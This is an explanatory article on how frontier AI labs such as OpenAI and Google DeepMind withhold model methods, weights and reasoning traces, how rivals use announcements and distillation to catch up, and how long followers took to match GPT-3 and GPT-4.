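# How frontier AI labs try to deny rivals the benefits of their results

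## What a leading lab can withhold and what rivals learn anyway

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These labs spend heavily on research, but a rival can often copy a finding for much less than the original work cost. Since about 2023 the labs have tried harder to prevent this. They publish less about how they build their models, hide the text the models write while working out an answer, forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs they buy, and limit or close suspicious-looking accounts. Followers, meaning developers who try to reproduce a capability that another has already shown, have continued to succeed, but it is unclear how much these measures delay them.

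### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights slightly at each position to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it is given, so a question may produce more questions. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions followed by good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL),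 the model generates many of its own attempts at a problem, a test or grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. RL suits mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. This kind of RL produced reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer.

AI labs use most of the compute (computing power) they pay for on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Labs use these experiments to learn which data and settings still work in a large model, and the results are much of what a lab withholds when it keeps its recipe secret.

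### What a lab can hold back

The method is the widest category. It covers the architecture (how the model arranges its computations), the training data, and the recipe (the stages, their settings, the scoring rules for RL, and the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips). A lab can describe its idea in a paper and still keep most of this secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) reports that OpenAI neither explained nor released its training software, and other researchers had to spend time working out a substitute. They used Megatron-LM, a public code base that began at the chip company NVIDIA, and at least four later projects similar to GPT-3 built on it.

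The weights are the finished model. If a lab publishes them (open weights), anyone with enough hardware can run the model the same day without having to reproduce it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private.

A lab that offers a private model through an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests and receive outputs, decides what to return. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company returns the answer and, on request, a summary of the reasoning, but not the full reasoning trace, even though customers pay for the trace's tokens as output. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer never sees.

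Outputs are harder to withhold because they are the product. A lab can set terms for their use or impose a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. It can also refuse access to particular customers or countries, or to everyone outside a chosen group. The lab can go further and keep the model's existence secret, which Cottier considers the most one developer can do without coordinating with others. Even that can leak. A 2020 press article seems to have referred to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it.

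Labs usually give both competition and safety as reasons for these measures, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 cites both in one sentence. Anthropic objects on competitive grounds to rivals training on its outputs. In a
 passage quoted in the Interconnects newsletter's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, it says they gain capabilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". OpenAI was initially cautious about releasing GPT-3 because of possible misuse, reasoning that the model itself was the hardest thing for bad actors to recreate. The two motives should be separated where the record allows, because they affect how to judge a measure. A few months' delay may be worth a lot to a company that sells subscriptions, but it helps safety only if somebody uses the time to prepare, or if the measure keeps the capability from people who could never build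 it themselves.

### What an announcement gives away

A lab that wants customers, investors or recruits has to tell them what its model can do, and rivals hear it too. Rivals learn that the result is achievable and usually learn the broad approach as well (a larger model, say, or RL on problems with checkable answers). Published test scores show them how far behind they are. If the lab sells access, they can also ask the model any question they like and compare its answers with those of their own model.

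Proof of feasibility is the knowledge that a result is achievable, even without any knowledge of the method. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of a book first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. The percentage is a figure of speech, but he thought this knowledge mattered a great deal. He argued that the one secret of the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible, and that it had already given this away. He expected capable scientists anywhere to need only a few more years to build one. The Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but its physicists also had design information from spies, so the episode doesn't show how much they gained just from knowing that a bomb was possible.

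Another lab's success affects rivals partly through their budgets. A director deciding whether to spend a year's compute on an untried idea must consider the chance that it cannot work at all, and the other lab's success removes most of that doubt. It also narrows the search, because a team whose first attempt fails can blame the attempt and keep going, where before it might have dropped the idea.

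GPT-3 gives a rough sense of how much rivals gain from learning about a result. Some researchers thought OpenAI's paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed everyone how much capability a lab could gain from scale alone. Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. He could not tell whether the speedup came from inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had already begun scaling up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

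Once one lab shows that a result is possible, rivals can often match it quickly. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

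A rival that knows a result is possible still has to do most of the work to achieve it. For developers who wanted a model like GPT-3, Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest obstacle, followed by the expertise to make a very large training run work. He thinks discovering the algorithms mattered less. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who learned the whole method on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would move on in the meantime. In practice, followers do not learn the whole method. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. Some of those experiments presumably repeat the leader's failures, because a lab that tries forty variants and releases one reveals at most that one.

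### Distillation

A follower with access to the leader's model can save further work by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The term goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to compress Google's large models into small ones that took less computing power to run. Their student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, the "soft targets", as well as from the right answers. A classifier given a picture of a BMW may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two carries information about what cars resemble that the label "BMW" lacks.

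Such probabilities are often too small to affect training, so the method first enlarges them. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities by

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution and lifts the small values into view. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, working alone, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another trial Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. Once they had corrected the student's built-in bias against that digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. All it knew of a 3 came from the probabilities that the teacher had given to "3" when looking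 at other digits.

An API does not supply these full distributions. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's APIs, a customer can request probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Reasoning models may provide less. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that some GPT-5 models rejected every such request and that others returned probabilities or an error depending on the settings.

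According to Interconnects, what people now call distillation is therefore closer to training on synthetic data. The follower sends the teacher many prompts, filters the replies and fine-tunes its own model to predict them token by token. The replies show which tokens the teacher produced, but little or nothing about the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. Soft targets, which include those probabilities, carry much more information per example, so a follower with only text should need more examples to learn the same thing.

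Rivals can still benefit from a model's text output alone. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut a follower's compute needs several-fold, though probably not enough to make up the ten-fold gap between many followers and the leaders. The size of the student model limits how well it performs. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weights reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. These students also learned from R1's full reasoning traces, and followers of OpenAI's models don't have access to such traces.

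RL also limits how much a rival can gain from distillation, because in RL a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. Interconnects concludes that distillation from stronger models has become harder as RL has become more important. A follower can give its model a good start by training it on a stronger model's answers, but then needs the infrastructure to run RL itself.

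### Two kinds of lag

Calendar lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Counterfactual lag is what the calendar lag would have been without the measure under discussion. Suppose a lab hides its model's reasoning traces and a follower matches the model ten months later, but would have needed only eight months if it could have seen the traces. The calendar lag is ten months, the counterfactual lag is eight, and hiding the traces delayed the follower by two. The other eight months are due to compute, engineering and whatever else the lab kept back.

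Outsiders can observe only the calendar lag, and their measurements are imperfect because they tend to date a capability from its announcement. Cottier cites an interview in which a senior member of OpenAI said that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out". The counterfactual lag must always be estimated. The estimate might come from a similar case without the measure, or from an experiment that gives the traces to one student model and withholds them from another.

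Secrecy can also slow the side that practises it. During the Second World War, an integral equation that Wiener had helped to solve came up in three American military projects. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, each had to find the solution for itself. Wiener put the delay at six months to a year, probably more. A lab that keeps its teams from sharing results with one another risks losing some of its lead in the same way.

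### Multiple discovery

Some teams that appear to follow a leading lab have reached the same result independently from the same earlier work, which is known as multiple discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. Two other sociologists had listed some 150 cases of multiple discovery by 1922.

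In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy reviewed attempts to measure how often researchers independently find the same thing, and arrived at about 2–3% for a typical academic paper. If that were the chance each year that someone else would find an idea, an idea its discoverer dropped would more likely than not stay unfound for twenty years. At 10% a year, the chance of its staying unfound that long falls to 12%. Clancy uses the 10% figure to illustrate what may hold for ideas whose importance people can see in advance, since these attract far more researchers. In structural biology, for example, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Everyone in the field can see the value of a more capable language model, so independent discovery is much more likely for advances in language models than for the average paper.

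The lag between a leading lab's result and a rival's can make secrecy look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on when the rival started. Suppose two labs start from the same public paper in the same month, and the second finishes five weeks after the first. The second lab copied nothing, and a lab that had started on the day of the announcement might have needed a year, but onlookers will think that the secret leaked or that the result was easy to copy. Now suppose the second lab starts ten months late, works at the same pace, and would have no use for the leader's recipe even if it could read it. It finishes ten months behind, and onlookers will credit the leader's secrecy for a gap that the later start explains.

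The announcement also prevents anyone from observing when rivals would have reached the result independently. Clancy notes that people capable of an independent discovery tend to hear of the first one and give up the search. AI developers are more likely to speed up, but their work is no longer independent. For GPT-3, Cottier tried to get round this problem by estimating when the field would otherwise have expected such a model. He combined two readings of the trend in training compute with one researcher's recollection, and put the date about 11 months after GPT-3 appeared, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months.

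## GPT-3 and GPT-4: methods published, then withheld

In 2020 OpenAI explained in some detail how it had built GPT-3, but in 2023 it declined to explain how it had built GPT-4. Rivals matched both models long ago, and the dates show how long they took with a published method and how long they took without one.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave other developers most of what they needed to plan a copy of GPT-3. The full model had 175 billion parameters, or weights, in 96 layers, and almost the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which was already public. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, in batches of 3.2 million, with a learning rate of 0.00006. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and a run can fail if it is too high. The paper also gives the corresponding figures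 for seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, so readers could see how to adjust the settings as a model grows.

Brown and colleagues described the training data in similar detail. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix, a second set of web pages 22%, two collections of books 8% each and Wikipedia 3%. Filtering had cut the Common Crawl portion from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They also showed that the model's prediction error kept falling along a smooth curve as they added compute, up to a hundred times more than earlier work had covered. This evidence that scaling worked, which had worried some researchers, was probably more valuable to a rival than any of the settings.

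OpenAI was more open about GPT-3 than about later models, but it still withheld the weights, training code and dataset, and sold access through an API. The GPT-3 paper describes the two book collections only as "internet-based", so nobody else could assemble the same ones. OpenAI also held the finished paper for about four months, by Ben Cottier's estimate, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

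### What followers did with it

The fullest account of the response is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It traces nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a model to be dense (every parameter takes part in processing every token) and trained to predict the next token using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. The other two were weaker models that interested him for other reasons. One was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, an independent collective that had set out to copy GPT-3 and stopped at 20 billion parameters. Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 people, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

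He focused on three ways a developer could obtain such a model. The first is open publication, in which the original developer lets others have it. The second is replication, in which a follower trains a model of identical architecture from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's scores. The third is incremental research, in which a developer slightly changes an existing method and produces something as good or better. Until May 2022, incremental research was the main route, and none of the models it produced had widely available weights.

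DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders could not obtain an equally good model until May 2022, 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, just close enough to meet Cottier's threshold for an equally good model. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, a group Cottier estimated at hundreds to thousands of people.

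Meta's reproduction of OpenAI's published method came out 23 months after the original, but most of that time had passed before Meta's team began. The project took 78 days, including 33 for the training run, and the paper came out about four months later. The wait also made the job cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million in compute and Meta $1.7 million, largely because Meta had chips up to six times as efficient and could use public software that had not existed in 2020.

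Cottier also estimated how much individual disclosures save followers. Hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, are expensive to find because each candidate value needs a trial run. He estimates that publishing all of them saves a follower 8% of the compute cost of copying the model, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. For a project like Meta's, that is around $440,000. EleutherAI used GPT-3's values instead of searching for its own. He estimates that this shortened its project by a month, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to three months.

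OpenAI also slowed other groups by withholding code and data. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months (90% interval one to six months) and Meta by two weeks (one to six weeks). The lack of a large dataset, and of code to make one, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. The missing training code thus delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer group, about four times as long as Meta, the more serious competitor. The withheld details seem to have mattered even less to the strongest rivals. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and Cottier thinks they were held back by not knowing how useful such a model would be or how predictably scale would improve it, which they could learn from the results alone.

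He argues that compute was the main obstacle, based on costs and on who succeeded. He estimates that compute for an average project of this kind cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as gathering the raw text. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, working alone or with an academic or state partner. EleutherAI depended on donated chips. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, estimated a 40–50% chance that more chips would have been enough to complete the full-sized copy.

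Cottier acknowledges that salaries are an imperfect measure of how hard it is to find the right people, and skilled staff and compute are partly interchangeable. He thinks that copying GPT-3 with $2 million for compute would have required staff and hardware that only three to seven labs had, while with $10 million, a team of four with two years of combined relevant experience could have afforded some failed runs. Many of his figures span a factor of ten, and all concern one narrow class of model, so his ranking of the obstacles deserves more trust than the numbers.

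Cottier ended his December 2022 study with forecasts about publication. He gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers (Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would become more closed on average, and a 65% chance that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Both came true, the first within months, and Google came to withhold much more than weights. He also gave a 70% chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier over the next five years while trying to spread the technology. Meta did roughly that in July 2024, when it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Cottier was right that companies would disclose less as their models became more valuable, and that others would publish more in reaction.

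### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) is 98 pages long with its appendices, but it covers the method in one paragraph on the second page. It discloses that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that its training data was partly public and partly licensed, and that OpenAI then fine-tuned it with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", OpenAI gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", the hardware, the training compute, the dataset construction or the training method. The report leaves out the equivalent of almost every number in the GPT-3 paper that would have helped a follower.

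The report gives much more detail about results. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from another developer under the same conditions. It placed around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had placed around the 10th.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had predicted part of GPT-4's performance in advance. It trained a series of small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

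$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, $C$ is the compute used in training, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Shortly after the large run began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's full training compute, and the prediction proved accurate. Rivals could learn from this that the approach still worked at much greater scale and that cheap experiments could guide an expensive run. But OpenAI left out the fitted values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the chart measures compute in units of GPT-4's total, so it shows the shape of the curve but not how much compute GPT-4 needed.

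The appendix on safety describes methods in more detail. In one, GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each reply as, for example, a proper refusal or an evasive one, and the classification became part of the reward in RL. In another, GPT-4 listed the invented facts in its own answers and rewrote the answers without them, which gave OpenAI pairs of better and worse replies to train on. Other developers were free to copy both methods. OpenAI seems to have been more willing to share methods that made a model behave better than methods that made it more capable, though the distinction is loose, since a model that invents fewer facts is also a better product.

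### Sutskever's defence and the critics

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason for keeping GPT-4's methods secret (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says ...*). OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate the model quickly. He said safety would become important later, once models could easily do serious harm. He also told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*).

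OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to collaborate freely with others. When Vincent asked about the change, Sutskever said the founders had been wrong, because it made no sense to open-source a technology that would one day be extremely powerful. He saw some merit in the argument that wider study of a model helps people develop safeguards, and said that OpenAI gave certain institutions access for that purpose. Asked whether OpenAI was keeping the dataset secret because of copyright, he replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI hid it for much the same reason as it hid the number of parameters.

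Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, doubted that competition and safety were the only motives, since artists were then suing Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, over copyrighted pictures in a dataset that anyone could inspect. If he was right, OpenAI would have had reason to hide its training data even without competitors. He also argued that users need to know what a model was trained on to judge where its biases make it unsuitable. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that, as a scientist, she could not rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but told Vincent that individual companies should not be making such decisions alone.

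Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, objected that OpenAI was protecting its place in the market and that "they aren't doing anything anyone else with resources cannot do", according to Vice. Patel and Wong (2023) made the same point in July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, writing that OpenAI kept the architecture closed "because what they've built is replicable". Sutskever had stressed that GPT-4 was hard to build and that nearly all of OpenAI had worked on it for a very long time. These views are compatible, because a method can take years to find and much less time to copy. A lab benefits from hiding such a method, but gains little from hiding one that well-funded rivals would soon find for themselves. The dispute is over how much of GPT-4 was of each kind, which outsiders could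 not determine from OpenAI's technical report.

Sutskever also forecast that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But in early 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that he favoured publishing more and that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August the company published the weights of two reasoning models, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has sections on their architecture, pretraining and post-training. OpenAI has continued to withhold the weights of its strongest models.

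### What reached rivals anyway

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how different ways of releasing the model would change what it called acceleration risk, the danger that a race would shorten timelines and lower safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3 would both reduce this risk. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work, partly because of the risk, but did not wait six more. It also acknowledged that quiet publicity has limited effect when people can try a striking new capability for themselves.

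Competitors could also use GPT-4. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its models of that name, includes an MMLU score for GPT-4 that Google's researchers obtained through OpenAI's API. Google could therefore run any test it liked on GPT-4, under its own conditions, and see where its own models fell short. API customers could also collect GPT-4's answers for distillation. API access did not reveal how many parameters GPT-4 had, but it gave competitors a precise level of performance to aim for.

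OpenAI's staff also indicated, in general terms, where the company thought GPT-4's gains had come from. Jakub Pachocki told Kahn that GPT-4 was more accurate partly because it was larger and had been trained on more data. Ryan Lowe described about six months of fine-tuning after pretraining, some of it on feedback from ChatGPT's users and some on conversations that GPT-4 had generated.

A plausible version of GPT-4's architecture came out within four months. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving car company, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each. He was describing a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of the network's alternative blocks, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses at once. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) also gives the main figures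 from Patel and Wong's report, which leaked from behind its paywall in July. Patel and Wong put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of roughly 111 billion parameters, two of which handle each token. They put the training data at 13 trillion tokens and the training cost at $63 million.

OpenAI did not confirm any of this. Hotz's eight experts and Patel and Wong's sixteen give similar totals, 1.76 and 1.78 trillion parameters, but an engineer would build the two designs differently. The most telling evidence comes from Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming framework PyTorch who then worked at Meta. He replied to Hotz that he "might have heard the same", and guessed that such information circulates but nobody wants to say it aloud. If he was right, the people most able to use the information knew parts of it before the public did.

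How much the leak helped is less clear. Google had published a large mixture-of-experts model years earlier, so the idea was not new, although it was useful to know that OpenAI had made it work at GPT-4's size. Patel and Wong considered the design essential and wrote that dense models would not scale further. But a year later Meta matched GPT-4 with a dense model, Llama 3.1 405B, so a follower did not need to copy the most closely guarded feature of GPT-4's architecture.

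### When rivals matched GPT-4

Google was the first to say that it had surpassed GPT-4. When it announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, it reported 90.04% on MMLU against 87.29% for GPT-4. Each model had written out its reasoning on every question 32 times, and the score depended largely on which answer most attempts agreed on. OpenAI's published figure came from a simpler procedure, in which the model sees five sample questions with answers and then answers once. By that method Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. *Gemini* contains both results, and Ultra leads only by the first method. Outsiders could not test Ultra themselves until Google opened it to the public in February 2024.

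Independent researchers could test Gemini Pro, the model below Gemini Ultra. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), they measured it at 65.22% on MMLU, against 80.48% for GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, and 68.81% for Mixtral, which they considered the best open model at the time. On WebArena, where a model has to complete tasks on websites, GPT-4 Turbo scored 14.90%, twice Gemini Pro's score and ten times Mixtral's. Nine months after GPT-4's release, the rival models in this comparison were still well behind. Google had reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro on the same five-example version of MMLU, more than six points above the researchers' result, which shows why it is unsafe to compare scores from different sources.

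Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has a better claim to be the first model to match GPT-4. It appeared on 4 March 2024, ten days short of a year after GPT-4, and Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) presents it as a new standard in reasoning, mathematics and coding. It scored 86.8% on MMLU with five examples, against GPT-4's 86.4%, according to Beebom's *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 AI Models; Beats GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra* (2024). That margin would prove little on its own, but Anthropic's figures, listed in Synthedia's *Anthropic Says it Just Dethroned GPT-4*, also put Opus ahead on nine other benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, code and graduate-level science. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024) that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in this way. However, the scores were Anthropic's own, and they compared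 Opus with the original GPT-4 when OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 Turbo. Opus had therefore caught up with where OpenAI had been a year earlier.

Llama 3.1 405B followed in July 2024, this time with weights that anyone could download. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that the model scored 91.6% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4. On Meta's multilingual version of MMLU, Llama scored 83.2% and GPT-4 scored 80.2%. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4o, still led on that test, with 85.5%.

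All these intervals start at GPT-4's release, but OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it. Counting from the end of training makes each interval about seven months longer.

| Model | Announced | Months after GPT-4's release | Months after GPT-4's training ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 9 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 | 19 |
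| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 23 |

Gemini Ultra's lag nearly doubles if it is counted from the end of GPT-4's training rather than from its release. The release date is better for measuring how quickly rivals responded to proof of feasibility, since that was when everyone saw what GPT-4 could do. Some may have started earlier, though. Kahn notes that people had known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on GPT-4, and according to Vice, Microsoft had been using it in Bing since November 2022. The end of training is better for measuring how far ahead OpenAI was. The seven-month gap between the two dates is also a result of withholding, because during that time OpenAI could build on a finished model that most of its competitors had never seen.

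The last column exaggerates the lead because it counts OpenAI's model from the end of training but the followers' models from their announcements. Anthropic finished Opus before announcing it in March 2024, but not before August 2023, because its training data runs up to that month. The gap between the end of OpenAI's training and the end of Anthropic's was therefore between 12 and 19 months.

### Comparing the two lags

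Cottier's seven months for Gopher run from the publication of the GPT-3 paper to the point when DeepMind had a trained model. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021, and Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. With these dates and the range for Opus, we can compare the two cases under three different rules.

| Months counted | GPT-3 to Gopher | GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus |
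|---|---|---|
| Leader's announcement to follower's end of training | 7 | 5 to 12 |
| Announcement to announcement | 19 | 12 |
| End of training to end of training | 14 | 12 to 19 |

Under the second rule, rivals took seven months less to match GPT-4, whose method OpenAI had withheld, than to match GPT-3. Under the other two rules, either model could have been matched faster. Meta's releases fit the second rule's result, since OPT-175B came 23 months after GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B came 16 months after GPT-4. These differences don't show that secrecy helps rivals catch up, because some other changes between 2020 and 2023 were large enough to hide any effect secrecy had.

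If the leaked figure is right, GPT-4's training run cost about five times as much as Cottier's estimate for GPT-3, an increase that would tend to slow followers down. But the money available had grown faster. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, the large technology companies were convinced that language models were worth paying for, and Patel and Wong called a training bill of tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars trivial for such firms. In 2020, Google and DeepMind had the means to build a GPT-3 but lacked the conviction. This lack of conviction had been the main obstacle for the strongest followers, and it was gone by 2023.

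GPT-4 also had more rivals than GPT-3. Patel and Wong named eight companies that they expected to match GPT-4 soon, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, and those three had all done so about a year later. Having more rivals shortens the lag even if none of them works faster, because the lag ends when the first one catches up. Suppose that each rival's time to catch up is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 30 months. With two rivals, the first will catch up after 14 months on average, and with eight, after less than nine. The numbers are invented, but in this example going from two rivals to eight shortens the lag by more than five months, as much as many of the delays that someone might attribute to secrecy.

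Former OpenAI staff had also founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. At least eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors went there, including Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on it, and Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. They left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they did not take its methods with them, but they had experience of training the largest language model of its day. No publication policy could have kept that experience from a rival. Unsurprisingly, Anthropic was the first to match GPT-4 across the board. The twelve months it took are a poor guide to how long a lab without such people would have needed.

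The contrast between the two releases is also less clear than OpenAI's publication policy suggests. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's code, data and weights, and much of what it withheld about GPT-4 seems to have leaked by July 2023.

Cottier's method of estimating the value of each disclosure separately is a better approach. If a full list of GPT-4's settings had saved a follower 8% of the compute, as with GPT-3, the saving on a run of the reported size would have been about $5 million, which is very little to Google. If the training code had saved a large company two weeks, as with Meta in 2022, withholding it would explain only a small part of a twelve-month lag. But these estimates are based on GPT-3, which was mostly an enlarged GPT-2, and OpenAI had almost three more years to accumulate unpublished improvements. A single improvement can save a lot of compute. DeepMind reported in 2022 that developers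 had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. By Cottier's estimate, this finding cut the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. If OpenAI had a finding of that size and kept it secret, followers would have lost far more than they had gained from all of GPT-3's settings.

Meta's route to a GPT-4-level model gives some idea of how much extra compute a follower needs when a lab withholds its methods. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 based on the leaked figures. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly twice as much, on a simpler design that required no knowledge of OpenAI's. Some of the extra compute went into making the model better than the original GPT-4, so not all of the difference came from lacking OpenAI's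 methods. By 2024, several companies could afford to double the compute and so did not need those methods.

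## Google DeepMind's publication delays and the wider fall in disclosure

OpenAI kept the methods behind GPT-4 secret when it released the model. Two years later, Google DeepMind tightened the rules for its researchers' papers in general, according to the Financial Times.

### DeepMind's new rules

The newspaper's story, published on 1 April 2025, cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, as The Next Web recounts in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's account of the story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to obtain several approvals before publishing. The embargo covered generative AI work that DeepMind considered strategically sensitive. Some staff said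 they could not publish certain papers at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release studies that would help competitors or show Gemini doing worse than rival models. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Of these kinds of paper, only one with a new method would help a rival build a better model. One showing Gemini losing to GPT-4 mainly helps customers choose, and one on flaws in OpenAI's models would help OpenAI fix them. Some of the new vetting therefore protected Google's reputation and its relations with other companies, and had little to do with its technical lead.

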